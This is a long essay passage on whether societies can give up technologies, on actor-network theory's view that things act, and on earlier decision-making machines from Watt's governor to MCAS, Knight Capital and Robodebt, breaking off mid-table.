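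Biologists have limited their own research more than once. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February. They asked for continued limits on some experiments but, as *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) points out, also offered safety guidelines and recommended that research go on. The US National Institutes of Health turned the guidelines into rules in 1976 and began to relax them in 1979, because the dangerous organisms people had feared did not appear. By 1982 Americans could buy insulin made by altered bacteria.

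*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Asilomar as evidence that scientists may voluntarily accept research prohibitions. Asilomar is good evidence for a short pause in a small field whose members depended on public grants, but it offers little evidence about a lasting ban, because the scientists did not want one.

Reproductive cloning has met firmer resistance. After Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, dozens of countries outlawed cloning people, and nobody has shown that a cloned child exists. The bans may not fully explain this, since Dolly was the only success in 277 attempts and most couples who cannot conceive have other options.

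In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes they could pass on to their own children. Researchers around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The rules had failed to stop one scientist, but others did not rush to copy him. In 2025, American start-ups began raising money for research on editing embryos, so this restraint may not last.

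### Where restraint failed

The world emitted about 22 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 1992, when governments signed the United Nations climate convention, and about 38 billion in 2025. Yet people can shut down a fossil-fuel industry. Britain, which opened the first public coal-fired power station in 1882, closed its last one in 2024. But no government has been willing to give up fossil fuels before it had another way to supply electricity and power transport. Fossil fuels are therefore the best evidence that giving up a technology can require more sacrifice than anyone will accept, though they are poor evidence that it is impossible.

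The nuclear arms race began despite serious attempts to prevent it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews studies of this period. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their work on fission secret, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later undermined the secrecy of the American bomb project. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of nuclear raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like a way to preserve the American lead. Hatz reports that the non-proliferation treaty of 1968 was more successful because by then each superpower could destroy the other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

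In between, the world's stock of warheads grew from a handful towards its peak. Each government firmly controlled its own arsenal, but none controlled the total, as Heisenberg had described. The later fall in numbers shows that he was wrong to think such a process was permanently beyond human control.

Work on biological weapons continued for a simpler reason. Soviet leaders controlled the technology all along, but other countries could not make them give it up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning the weapons, which provided for no inspectors, and then secretly built the largest programme of its kind in history. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant at Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow admitted the truth only in 1992. Melman's remark that men can be captives only of other men fits this case better than anything in Ellul.

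Encryption was harder to contain because it is only information. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* recounts that the United States classed cryptographic techniques as munitions until 1996. By then the American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a strong encryption program that people copied across borders at no cost.

### Did Japan give up the gun?

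Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, gave the most famous example of a society abandoning a technology. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) he argued that Japan, which had used guns on a huge scale in the sixteenth century, turned away from them after 1637 and went back to the sword for more than two hundred years. Kirkus Reviews called Japan's reversal "history's one instance of successfully turning back the clock".

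*Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto 2018) shows that Japanese historians reject the story that Japan abandoned firearms. In 1687, peasants in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had only 200. In part of the Kumamoto domain, the number of guns held by peasants rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641. Villagers used them to hunt and to drive animals off the crops. *Tools and regalia* (Galindo García 2026) describes how guns became farm tools for commoners and emblems of rank for the ruling class.

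Part of Perrin's account may still hold. Gunsmiths needed the government's permission to sell, many went out of business, and flintlocks never replaced the older matchlocks, although the Japanese knew of them. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes the historian Alexander Astroth, who holds that the shogunate deliberately ended manufacture and innovation, and that peace alone does not explain it. Even so, the improvement of guns and their use in war stopped under a government that had no civil war to fight and hardly any foreign rivals. Dafoe would expect restraint to last under these conditions. When American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese began to rearm.

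### Technologies resisted despite incentives

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely effects of AI, set out to collect such cases more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for situations in which someone could have expected to gain a great deal from a technology but held back because it would harm others. The researchers find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and searching the literature, then investigate promising ones using a standard set of questions. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, last updated in October 2023, lists three cases they had investigated and eleven that were merely plausible, including CFCs and airships.

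AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) contrasts France, which gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, with countries that rejected nuclear power. Italians voted against it in 1987, after the Chernobyl accident, and the country had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011. Germany decided to leave nuclear power after the Fukushima accident that year and closed its last reactors in April 2023. The study cites one estimate that closing half the German plants led to $1.6 billion a year in operating costs, $1.8 billion in climate damage and 1,100 extra deaths from air pollution, while saving $0.2 billion by avoiding waste and accidents.

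These figures are good evidence that people do not always adopt the efficient method. They fit the project's definition less well, because Germans who marched against reactors were presumably afraid for themselves as well as for others.

The American case is less clear. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s and took 2.4 times as long to build, which AI Impacts attributes mainly to changing safety rules. The researchers could not tell whether anyone had meant the rules to stop construction. If nobody did, the halt is an example of drift, an outcome no one chose. Governments have also begun to reconsider their limits on nuclear power. Belgium repealed its phase-out law in May 2025, and that month the White House ordered a reform of the American nuclear regulator. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) criticizes that effort as a weakening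 of safety rules to power AI.

The second case is geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. In a 2023 study, AI Impacts estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of the century. Scientists hardly wrote about it until the Nobel laureate Paul Crutzen broke the taboo in 2006. The number of papers then rose from one or two a year to more than 50 in 2009. Opponents blocked both outdoor experiments that researchers had attempted since 2010, but in 2025 a British government agency agreed to fund several small ones.

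The third concerns trials in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests that earlier trials might have saved a month and many thousands of lives. But it counts at least 60 such trials between 1970 and 2018, so doctors have used the method sparingly but never abandoned it.

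Rick Korzekwa, who wrote that summary, raises the biggest doubt himself, which is that huge benefits to the world are a temptation only if somebody can collect them. A drug company would not have earned much more by finishing its vaccine a month sooner, and no country can charge the others for a cooler climate. Refusing to spend a few billion dollars on something that would mostly benefit others shows less restraint than turning down a trillion dollars.

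### Collingridge's dilemma

Jeffrey Heninger, who researched the three cases, later concluded in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing the spread of one that exists. The encryption case supports this. Early action is therefore more likely to work, but people seldom know enough about the harm at that stage to justify it.

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described a "dilemma of control", in which the spread of a technology reveals its harms but also makes them harder to act on. One of his examples is the British royal commission on the motor car in the first decade of the twentieth century, which thought the worst problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that early designs keep changing, and that their effects show only once people have built them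 in quantity and arranged their lives around them. The commissioners' judgment was therefore not a result of carelessness.

Collingridge advised people to make decisions that would be easy to correct if they turned out to be wrong. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

The scientists at Asilomar followed this advice fairly closely, setting strict limits when they knew little and loosening them as they learned more. Late control can also succeed. Governments got rid of nearly all CFCs even though the first warning came more than forty years after they were first sold, but doing so was expensive and the ozone layer takes decades to recover.

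Geoengineering shows that people learn about a technology by trying it. Collingridge's dilemma leaves this out, because it suggests that knowledge comes with time. People oppose outdoor experiments partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe, and nobody can show that without experiments. Early restraint may therefore prolong this lack of knowledge.

### What the record can support

People on both sides choose examples that suit their view. Those who think technology can't be stopped cite the atom bomb, while AI Impacts looked for promising cases of restraint. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay or restraint, though he says many still need much more analysis. In *The History, Epistemology and Strategy of Technological Restraint*, he argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because the weapons states built are better known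 than those they abandoned. For instance, most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered never produced a weapon.

His point is fair, but the list also includes doubtful examples. One is the Tokugawa "ban" on firearms. Another is the flying shuttle, a simple aid to weaving that nobody seems to have thought of for thousands of years, so its absence wasn't a refusal. Electric cars lost to petrol cars early in the last century. Maas attributes this to drivers finding petrol cars more masculine, but the batteries of the time were also poor.

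The cases from Maas and AI Impacts can show that restraint is possible, which is enough to refute Heidegger, but not how often it succeeds. Measuring that would require listing all the technologies that experts in a given year considered feasible, useful and dangerous, and only then checking what became of them, which neither Maas nor AI Impacts has done.

Most of the refused technologies had substitutes. Refrigerators could use gases other than CFCs, nuclear tests could move underground, passengers could fly on subsonic planes, and Germany could replace nuclear power with coal and wind. When President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States still had nuclear weapons. Fossil fuels had no equally cheap replacement for most of the period in which governments promised to cut their use. This pattern favours the view that whether a society gives up a technology depends on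 how much it would lose by doing so.

However, the availability of a substitute can depend on policy as well as luck. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had largely dropped its search for alternatives by the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when regulation seemed likely. Governments that threaten a ban can thus lower its cost, though the cost is still real.

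Whether delay counts as control depends on why people want it. Italy has gone without nuclear power for more than thirty-five years, and its government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow reactors again. If they return, Ellul could say that technique prevailed in the end, but Italians who feared a nuclear accident at home will have lived half a lifetime without reactors there. If people fear an irreversible harm, delay helps only if they use it to make the technology safer or find something better. The scientists at Asilomar used their delay this way, but people have learned very little about the risks of geoengineering during the years without tests.

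## Have artifacts always acted?

In the 1980s the French sociologists Bruno Latour and Michel Callon and their British colleague John Law developed *actor-network theory*, which describes humans and things in the same terms, as actors linked in networks. It counts anything that affects what happens as an actor, so by this definition artifacts were acting long before computers existed. The theory rejects an assumption people usually make when they ask whether a society can give up a technology, that either the people or the technology must be in charge.

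### Doors and speed bumps

*Where Are the Missing Masses?* (Latour, 1992) begins with a notice on a door in Paris one freezing February, announcing that the "groom", the French name for an automatic door-closer, was on strike and asking visitors to keep the door closed. Latour takes the joke seriously. To find out what a thing does, he suggests imagining what people would have to do without it. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then rebuild it, whereas a hinged door needs only a gentle push. In Latour's terms, the builders have *delegated* the rest of the work to the hinge.

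But hinges do not make visitors shut the door behind them. The owners could hire a porter, but he may do the job well for two months and then fall asleep. They could instead delegate the task to a machine. A strong spring slams the door, so regular visitors learn to keep their distance and strangers get bloody noses. A hydraulic closer stores energy from each person who pushes the door open and uses it to close the door slowly and more gently. But the push takes some strength, and Latour's small nephews and his grandmother could not get in without help. Latour calls the behaviour that a device requires of its users *prescription*. Borrowing a point from Winner, he adds that such a door discriminates against the very young and the very old.

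Engineers can delegate rules as well as tasks to objects. In *Pandora's Hope*, Latour (1999) describes a university that wants drivers to slow down on campus. Drivers who obey a sign do so out of concern for the students or respect for the law, while drivers who meet a speed bump slow down to protect their car's suspension. The result is the same, and the bump enforces the engineers' rule day and night without the engineers being there.

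A speed bump enforces the rule to slow down on everybody, including an ambulance that a police officer could wave through. Latour shows convincingly how much public order depends on objects such as speed bumps and door springs. But the engineers delegated only the rule to the bump, so nobody is there to decide when to make an exception.

### The gun and the gunman

Latour also argues that things can change what people want. His chapter *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* discusses the American debate over gun control. Campaigners for gun control say that guns kill people, and the National Rifle Association (NRA) replies that people kill people. The campaigners believe a gun can turn a decent citizen into a criminal, while the NRA holds that it adds nothing to its owner's intentions and only makes killing more efficient.

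Latour thinks both sides go wrong by starting with a person and a gun whose characters are already fixed. He asks what happens to the goal when an angry man picks up a gun. The man may do exactly what he meant to do, and then the gun is a tool. Or the gun's function may replace his aim. More often, according to Latour, a new goal appears, as when someone who wanted only to injure now wants to kill. The actor is then the man and the gun together, which Latour calls a "citizen-gun". He uses the word *actant* for anything that acts, human or not, because people seldom call a thing an agent.

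He offers no evidence that this is the most common outcome. Researchers could compare similar quarrels with and without a gun within reach, but they would also need to know what each person wanted beforehand. More deaths in the quarrels with a gun would not settle the matter, since the NRA already accepts that guns kill efficiently.

If Latour is right, the choice between calling technology a tool and calling it autonomous is false. He describes "the myth of the Neutral Tool" and "the myth of the Autonomous Destiny" as mirror images. He criticizes Heidegger for the second myth, but the argument also counts against Ellul, who thought that people merely record what technique requires. Latour holds that neither people nor technology masters the other, because each changes the other's goals.

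### Callon's scallops

Callon's *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986) applies the method to living things. By the early 1970s, fishermen had nearly wiped out the scallops near Brest in Brittany, and the stock in the nearby Bay of St Brieuc was also falling. Three French marine biologists had seen a remedy in Japan, where scallop larvae attached themselves to nets in the sea and grew there, safe from starfish. Nobody knew whether the French species would do the same.

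The biologists needed the fishermen to leave the young scallops alone, other scientists to accept the results, and the larvae to attach themselves. Callon's rule of *generalized symmetry* requires him to use one vocabulary for all of them, so he writes that the biologists "negotiated" with the larvae, for example by trying different materials for the nets. About a hundred larvae attached themselves in the first trial. Callon compares counting them to counting votes, because in both cases a few individuals represent many others who are silent.

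In the following years the nets stayed almost empty. Then, one Christmas Eve, the fishermen dredged up the scallops that the biologists had been protecting on the seabed. Callon calls both events dissidence, in which a population disowned those who had spoken for it.

He warns readers in a note not to take this as anthropomorphism. It does not matter to him whether genes or something else explains the scallops' conduct. The biologists needed the larvae to attach themselves just as they needed the fishermen to wait, and "they therefore act". Describing both in the same terms shows that the project could fail because of the larvae as well as the fishermen. But it hides a difference that the biologists acted on. After the two failures, they altered the equipment for the larvae but started a campaign to educate the fishermen, presumably because only the fishermen could be taught.

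### Pickering and the bubble chamber

The sociologist Andrew Pickering wanted to keep that difference. In *The Mangle of Practice*, an article he expanded into a book in 1995, Pickering (1993) agrees that things act but attributes intentions only to humans. He uses *material agency* to mean the capacity of things to affect what happens, whether or not they have intentions. A scientist pursuing a goal meets a *resistance*, which is anything that blocks the way, and makes an *accommodation* by changing the equipment, the theory or the goal. Pickering compares this process to a mangle, an old machine for squeezing water out of washing, because whatever goes in comes out changed.

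His main example is the bubble chamber, a particle detector that Donald Glaser invented at the University of Michigan. In the early 1950s physicists used cloud chambers, tanks of vapour in which droplets form along a particle's path, but they were recording very few of the newly discovered "strange" particles. Glaser reasoned that a denser material would give the particles more to hit. After several failures, he found in 1952 that he could make bubbles form along the particles' paths in a superheated liquid by releasing the pressure.

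Glaser wanted to use his chamber on cosmic rays, which arrive unpredictably, so he connected it to a detector that triggered it whenever a particle came through. No tracks appeared. He tried other triggers, including one that responded to the plink of the liquid beginning to boil. Eventually he concluded that the tracks vanished faster than the chamber could expand. He gave up on cosmic rays and took the chamber to particle accelerators, where particles arrive at known times.

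This was a concession, because Glaser disliked the large teams that worked at accelerators. To keep his own project small, he built a compact chamber filled with liquid xenon, which is very dense. The chamber again showed no tracks until he added ethylene, as colleagues at Los Alamos had suggested. Glaser had begun with one graduate student and $2,000 from his university, but the xenon project employed nine people, including him, and cost about $50,000. Pickering argues that nobody could have predicted how the chamber or Glaser's way of working would change.

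Yet the equipment did not determine the result. A resistance exists only in relation to someone's purpose. The chamber's slowness was an obstacle for Glaser because he wanted to study cosmic rays, and it no longer mattered once he moved to an accelerator. Luis Alvarez, who had no objection to large teams, developed the same invention at Berkeley into a 72-inch-long chamber filled with liquid hydrogen, in a project that received $2.5 million. Pickering therefore denies that his view implies technological determinism.

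He reserves intentions to humans because people imagine future states and try to bring them about, and he sees no reason to suppose that televisions or DNA molecules do so. Glaser had a detector in mind for years before he had one that worked, but the chamber produced tracks without any such goal.

### Who speaks for the scallops?

Harry Collins and Steven Yearley defended the older sociology of science, which gave all agency to people. Their objection in *Epistemological chicken* (1992), as Pickering summarizes it, is a dilemma. A sociologist who wants to include the scallops can report what biologists said about them, but those statements are human products, so the sociologist is still studying humans. Or the sociologist can try to say what the scallops really did, but biologists know far more about that, so the sociologist has to take their word for it. Sociologists such as Pinch and Bijker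 had refused to explain a scientific belief by saying that nature made it true, and the new method seemed to give scientists back the authority to say what nature does.

Latour and Callon (1992), in *Don’t throw the Baby out with the Bath school!*, answer that only their own programme offers a way out of this difficulty. According to Pickering, they rely on semiotics, the study of signs. A character in a text can turn out to be a person, a thing or an illusion, and a reader can follow these changes without deciding what is real. Pickering finds the answer ingenious but thinks they retreat from studying things to studying texts about things.

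His own answer depends on timing. During the research, the scientist does not know what the material will do either. A sociologist can watch Glaser try one arrangement after another without accepting his explanation of the results. This caution seems wise, because physicists later abandoned the model of bubble formation that Glaser had relied on all along.

Pickering's answer works well for a blank photograph or an empty net, which anyone can see, but less well for a result that only experts can read. In Brittany, scientists had to agree on how many attached larvae were enough to show that the species attaches itself. Callon needed somebody's standard to say whether the first trial succeeded, and that standard came from the biologists.

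### A hinge and a murderer

Another objection is that a theory in which everything acts gives no way to distinguish a hinge from a murderer. The historians of science Simon Schaffer and Steven Shapin raised a related objection to Pickering, arguing that agency and intention belong together, so nobody should speak of material agency. Pickering replies that people have long used "agency" more loosely. In 1841 the scholar William Whewell wrote that work could be done by various agencies, "by men, by horses, by water, by wind, by steam".

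This defends the word, but the worry about murder remains. Pickering can answer it, because on his account only the murderer intended anything. Latour has more trouble answering it, since he writes that the actants must share responsibility for an action. A theory that assigns the action to the whole system might seem to support Eichmann's plea that he was only a cog.

One possible reply is that actor-network theory does not try to assign blame. Latour (1999), in *On recalling ANT*, calls it more a method than an alternative theory of society. The method can help to find the people responsible. Latour says that B-52s do not fly and that the US Air Force does, which directs attention from the bomber to the institution that sent it. If a bank says that its software refused a loan, an investigator using his method would ask who installed the software and who chose its rules. But after listing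 everyone and everything that contributed, the investigator needs to distinguish causing harm from intending it to decide whom to blame, and the theory's shared vocabulary for people and things leaves that distinction out.

### Was AI the first technology to act?

Latour and Callon hold that even a speed bump acts, so on their view Harari is wrong to say that AI acts and a printing press does not. But acting in their sense requires neither goals nor choosing among options. Harari's main claim is about making decisions, and a speed bump makes no decisions, since it slows an ambulance just as it slows any other car.

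Latour's argument is a stronger objection to Harari's idea of a tool as something its user fully controls. If a gun can change what its owner wants, very few things are tools in this sense. Margaryan's view that people use AI for their own purposes faces a similar difficulty. A student may open a chatbot to check an essay and end up asking it to write one. The purpose is still her own, but it is not the one she started with.

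In Latour's comparison of a hinge with a porter, the hinge needs little more than oil once a carpenter has fitted it, whereas an employer has to keep the porter disciplined every day. By this measure, an AI program whose owner must keep checking what it does is more like the porter. The difference is one of degree, though, since door-closers also break down.

Pickering's version leaves more room for AI to differ from earlier artifacts. Unlike a television, a program that draws up a plan and revises it when a step fails might seem to work towards a future state. Whether this amounts to having a goal depends on how one defines agency.

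*Between Puppet and Actor* (Sun and Gualeni, 2025) discusses whether AI agents differ in kind from earlier artifacts, though it mentions actor-networks only in passing. Sun and Gualeni had the language model GPT-4 play a girl called Lily. When asked what she could see from her window, "Lily" described old trees and a squirrel that nobody had put in the instructions. The writers of *Façade*, an earlier computer game in which players talk to the characters, had to anticipate such content. Sun and Gualeni therefore place AI agents somewhere between a puppet and a human actor, which suggests a difference of degree. But they draw a firm line at authorship, because they think an author must be conscious and take part voluntarily, and that current AI agents meet neither condition.

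Latour makes no such distinction among artifacts. He mentions doors that detect visitors or check electronic passes, and treats them as more sophisticated versions of the door-closer. But a door that checks passes opens only for some people. That is much closer to what Harari means by a decision than anything a hinge does, and such doors existed decades before ChatGPT.

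## Which earlier machines already made decisions?

A door that opens only for valid passes compares what it reads with a rule and acts on the result. Machines that do this are much older than electronics. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) count a water clock from about 250 BCE among the forerunners of today's AI agents. Ktesibios of Alexandria built it with a regulator that kept the flow of water constant. If adjusting to circumstances is enough to count as deciding, machines made decisions more than two thousand years before AI, and Harari's claim that AI was first is wrong. Most people would expect more of a decision, so it matters how much each machine selected, whose rule it followed and who could overrule it.

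### From the governor to the thermostat

A *feedback controller* measures a quantity, compares it with a target and acts to reduce the difference. Bissell's *A History of Automatic Control* describes an early one by the Dutch inventor Cornelius Drebbel, who died in 1633. An alcohol thermometer worked a valve in a furnace flue, and the user set the temperature by turning screws.

At the end of the 1780s, James Watt's firm added a governor to its steam engines after his partner saw a similar device in a London flour mill. As the engine speeds up, two spinning balls swing outward and a linkage partly closes the steam valve. When a heavier load slows the engine, the balls drop and the valve opens. England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control*.

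The simplest rule makes the correction proportional to the error:

output = gain × (target − measurement)

Lund University's *Feedback* (2018) applies this rule to Watt's engine and shows that the engine never quite reaches its target speed under load. If the error fell to zero, the correction would too, and the load would slow the engine again.

A heated room behaves in the same way. Suppose it would settle 10 degrees below the target with the heating off, and the controller has a loop gain of 9. This means that each degree of error makes the heater warm the room by 9 degrees, once the temperature has settled. If the remaining error is *e*, the heater supplies 9*e* degrees, so

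*e* = 10 − 9*e*, which gives *e* = 10/(1 + 9) = 1.

The room stays 1 degree below the target. A loop gain of 99 would reduce the gap to a tenth of a degree, but a high gain can make a slow system overshoot and swing back and forth. In one of Lund's examples, the swings die out at a gain of 3 but grow at a gain of 7. Later controllers remove the error by adding it up over time and increasing the output until the error is gone. Many household thermostats use a cruder rule and switch the heating fully on or off.

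All these devices select their output, but not their target, what they measure, or the rule that connects the two. A thermostat selects how much heat to supply at a given moment, but somebody sets the target on a dial, and the thermostat measures the temperature at only one spot on the wall. If a lamp warms that spot, the heating stays off even when the rest of the room is cold. Some philosophers would still call a thermostat an agent, but its share of the decision is very small.

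### Autopilots and torpedoes

In June 1914 Lawrence Sperry flew a seaplane past judges near Paris with his hands in the air while his mechanic walked out on the wing. Bissell explains that four gyroscopes held a platform steady, and that the equipment measured the aircraft's tilt from it and moved the control surfaces to compensate. It also varied the strength of its corrections with the aircraft's speed. Sperry had set the target, level flight, and could take back the controls at any time.

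Automatic landing extended the same principle to a whole manoeuvre. In June 1965 a British European Airways Trident touched down automatically at Heathrow with passengers on board. The system followed radio beams from the airport and, near the ground, raised the nose according to the aircraft's measured height. The Trident's designers installed three parallel channels so that two could overrule a faulty third. This automated part of the job of overruling the machine, though the pilots could still take over.

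In 1943, Germany and the United States both brought homing torpedoes into service that steered towards the sound of a ship's propellers. The crew chose when to fire but could not control the torpedo afterwards, when its course depended on what its underwater microphones picked up. It could turn towards the submarine that had launched it, so German crews had orders to dive after firing. Allied ships towed noisemakers to draw the German torpedoes away. A homing torpedo selected a target only in the sense that it followed the loudest suitable noise, but no person confirmed what was making that noise.

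The US Navy's Phalanx gun, which entered service in 1980, chooses its targets by a more elaborate rule. Its radar detects objects approaching the ship, and its computer identifies threats from their speed and course. In automatic mode it then aims and fires without an order. Officers decide when to use that mode and can hold fire, but they may have only seconds to act when a missile approaches. During the Gulf War in February 1991, the Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released as a decoy for an incoming missile, and several rounds hit the *Missouri*.

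### Loans and trades

In 1958 the American company Fair, Isaac began selling credit scoring systems, which gave loan applicants points for such things as years in the same job. Statisticians worked out the points from the records of earlier borrowers, and the lender chose the score below which it would refuse a loan. Staff could make exceptions if their employer allowed it, and they could find the reason for a refusal by adding up the points. Harari's example is new because the bank staff cannot find the reason, not because a machine made the decision.

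Trading programs choose when to buy and sell, often faster than anyone can follow. On 6 May 2010 an investment fund used one to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The fund's staff had set it to sell at 9 per cent of the trading volume of the previous minute, whatever the price. Other traders' programs began passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster as prices collapsed. Before the fund's staff intervened, an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

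### Boeing's MCAS

Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner a program called MCAS, which lowered the nose when the aircraft seemed to be climbing too steeply. It relied on one of two sensors measuring the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the captain raised it more than twenty times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, a false reading set off the same sequence on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and 157 people died.

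MCAS did what its rule required for the reading it received. The rule was bad because it let one sensor trigger a powerful correction repeatedly. During development, Boeing had increased how far each correction moved the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and it had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

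Pilots could cut off the motor with a switch. The day before the Lion Air crash, a crew flying the same aircraft used it and landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used it too, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand and turned the motor back on. This was close to Wiener's warning that a working switch is of little use to people who cannot follow what the machine is doing. Boeing later changed MCAS to compare both sensors and act only once each time the aircraft climbs too steeply. Those changes suggest that the main fault lay in the rule and in the engineers and regulators who accepted it.

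### Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American brokerage, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading on 1 August 2012. The market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight used a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last, and nobody checked the work.

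The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete, but in 2005 programmers moved the counter elsewhere without retesting the function. The new code used a signal that had formerly switched the old function on. When customers' orders arrived with that signal, the eighth server kept sending new orders without stopping. It turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, about 1,500 trades a second.

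Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight had not designed them as warnings and staff did not usually read them. Once trading began, senior staff saw huge positions building, but the screen that showed them could not stop new orders. Technicians then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those as well.

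The loss is hard to blame on a choice by the machine. The old function had no way to stop, and people had activated it by accident. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the loss. It also faulted Knight for having no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. The machine's speed made the missing limit much more costly, since a clerk who misread 212 orders could not have placed 4 million trades before anyone noticed.

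### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method. The system took a person's income for the year from tax records and divided it equally among the 26 fortnights. If this average was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight, the system issued a request for evidence to explain the difference. Anyone who could not supply it received a demand for repayment.

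Someone might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Their annual income is A$26,000, so averaging assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight. They truthfully reported no income while out of work, but the calculation makes it look as if they concealed A$1,000 in each of those 13 fortnights.

The Royal Commission that investigated Robodebt called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, 2023). *Accountability and justice* estimates that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 victims, and SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government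 at more than A$2.4 billion.

Anton van den Hengel, director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning in Adelaide, pointed out in a 2023 statement that the Robodebt scheme used no AI. He said it applied ordinary human decisions on a large scale. The Royal Commission nevertheless found that removing the human element was "a key factor in the harm it did", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Both can be right, because people wrote the faulty rule, but an official who had to look at each file might have asked for payslips before claiming a debt.

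People also protected the rule after others had questioned it, and of the three failures, this one has the least to do with anything the machine selected. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 as they prepared the proposal for ministers, and that another misled the Ombudsman who investigated the scheme in 2017. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only after its chief legal adviser said in September 2019 that parts of the process broke the law.

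The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review. But an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) objects that in some current Australian assessments, a reviewer can only order the system to assess the person again. If so, officials could easily have kept the power to overrule the machine but gave it up.

### Ten levels of automation

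*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles, gave engineers a scale for how much of a decision people hand over to a machine. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) revised the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table summarizes the revised levels and adds an example of each.

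| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Steering a boat by hand |
| 2 | Lists all the options | A timetable program that shows every train |
| 3 | Narrows them to a few | A route planner that offers three roads |
| 4 | Recommends one | A credit score that a loan officer may disregard |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if a person approves | An air-defence system that waits for an officer's order |
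| 6 | Allows a person limited time to veto, then acts | Phalanx in automatic mode, with an officer ready to hold fire |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | Automatic landing |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | A household thermostat |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | MCAS |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to any person | A homing torpedo after launch |

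Some of these placements are debatable. MCAS gave pilots no message that it was acting, which puts it near the top of the scale, but they could still switch off the motor. The scale treats being informed and being able to intervene as one thing, whereas the pilots in the two crashes could intervene without being informed. Robodebt resembles level 6 because it allowed time for an objection, but the person who had to object was the one accused of owing money, not an official supervising the system. Parasuraman and his co-authors dealt with part of this difficulty by rating four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

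A torpedo from 1943 reaches level 10 on the scale because nobody could call it back, although it did little more than turn towards a noise. The scale measures how far people have withdrawn from a decision, not how much the machine contributes to it.

### A ladder of decision-making

Machines can also be ranked by how much of a decision people leave to them. The table shows which levels they had reached before large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT.

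| Rung | What the machine selects | What people supply | Earlier machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed target | How strongly to act | The target, the measure and the rule | Watt's governor, thermostats, Sperry's autopilot |
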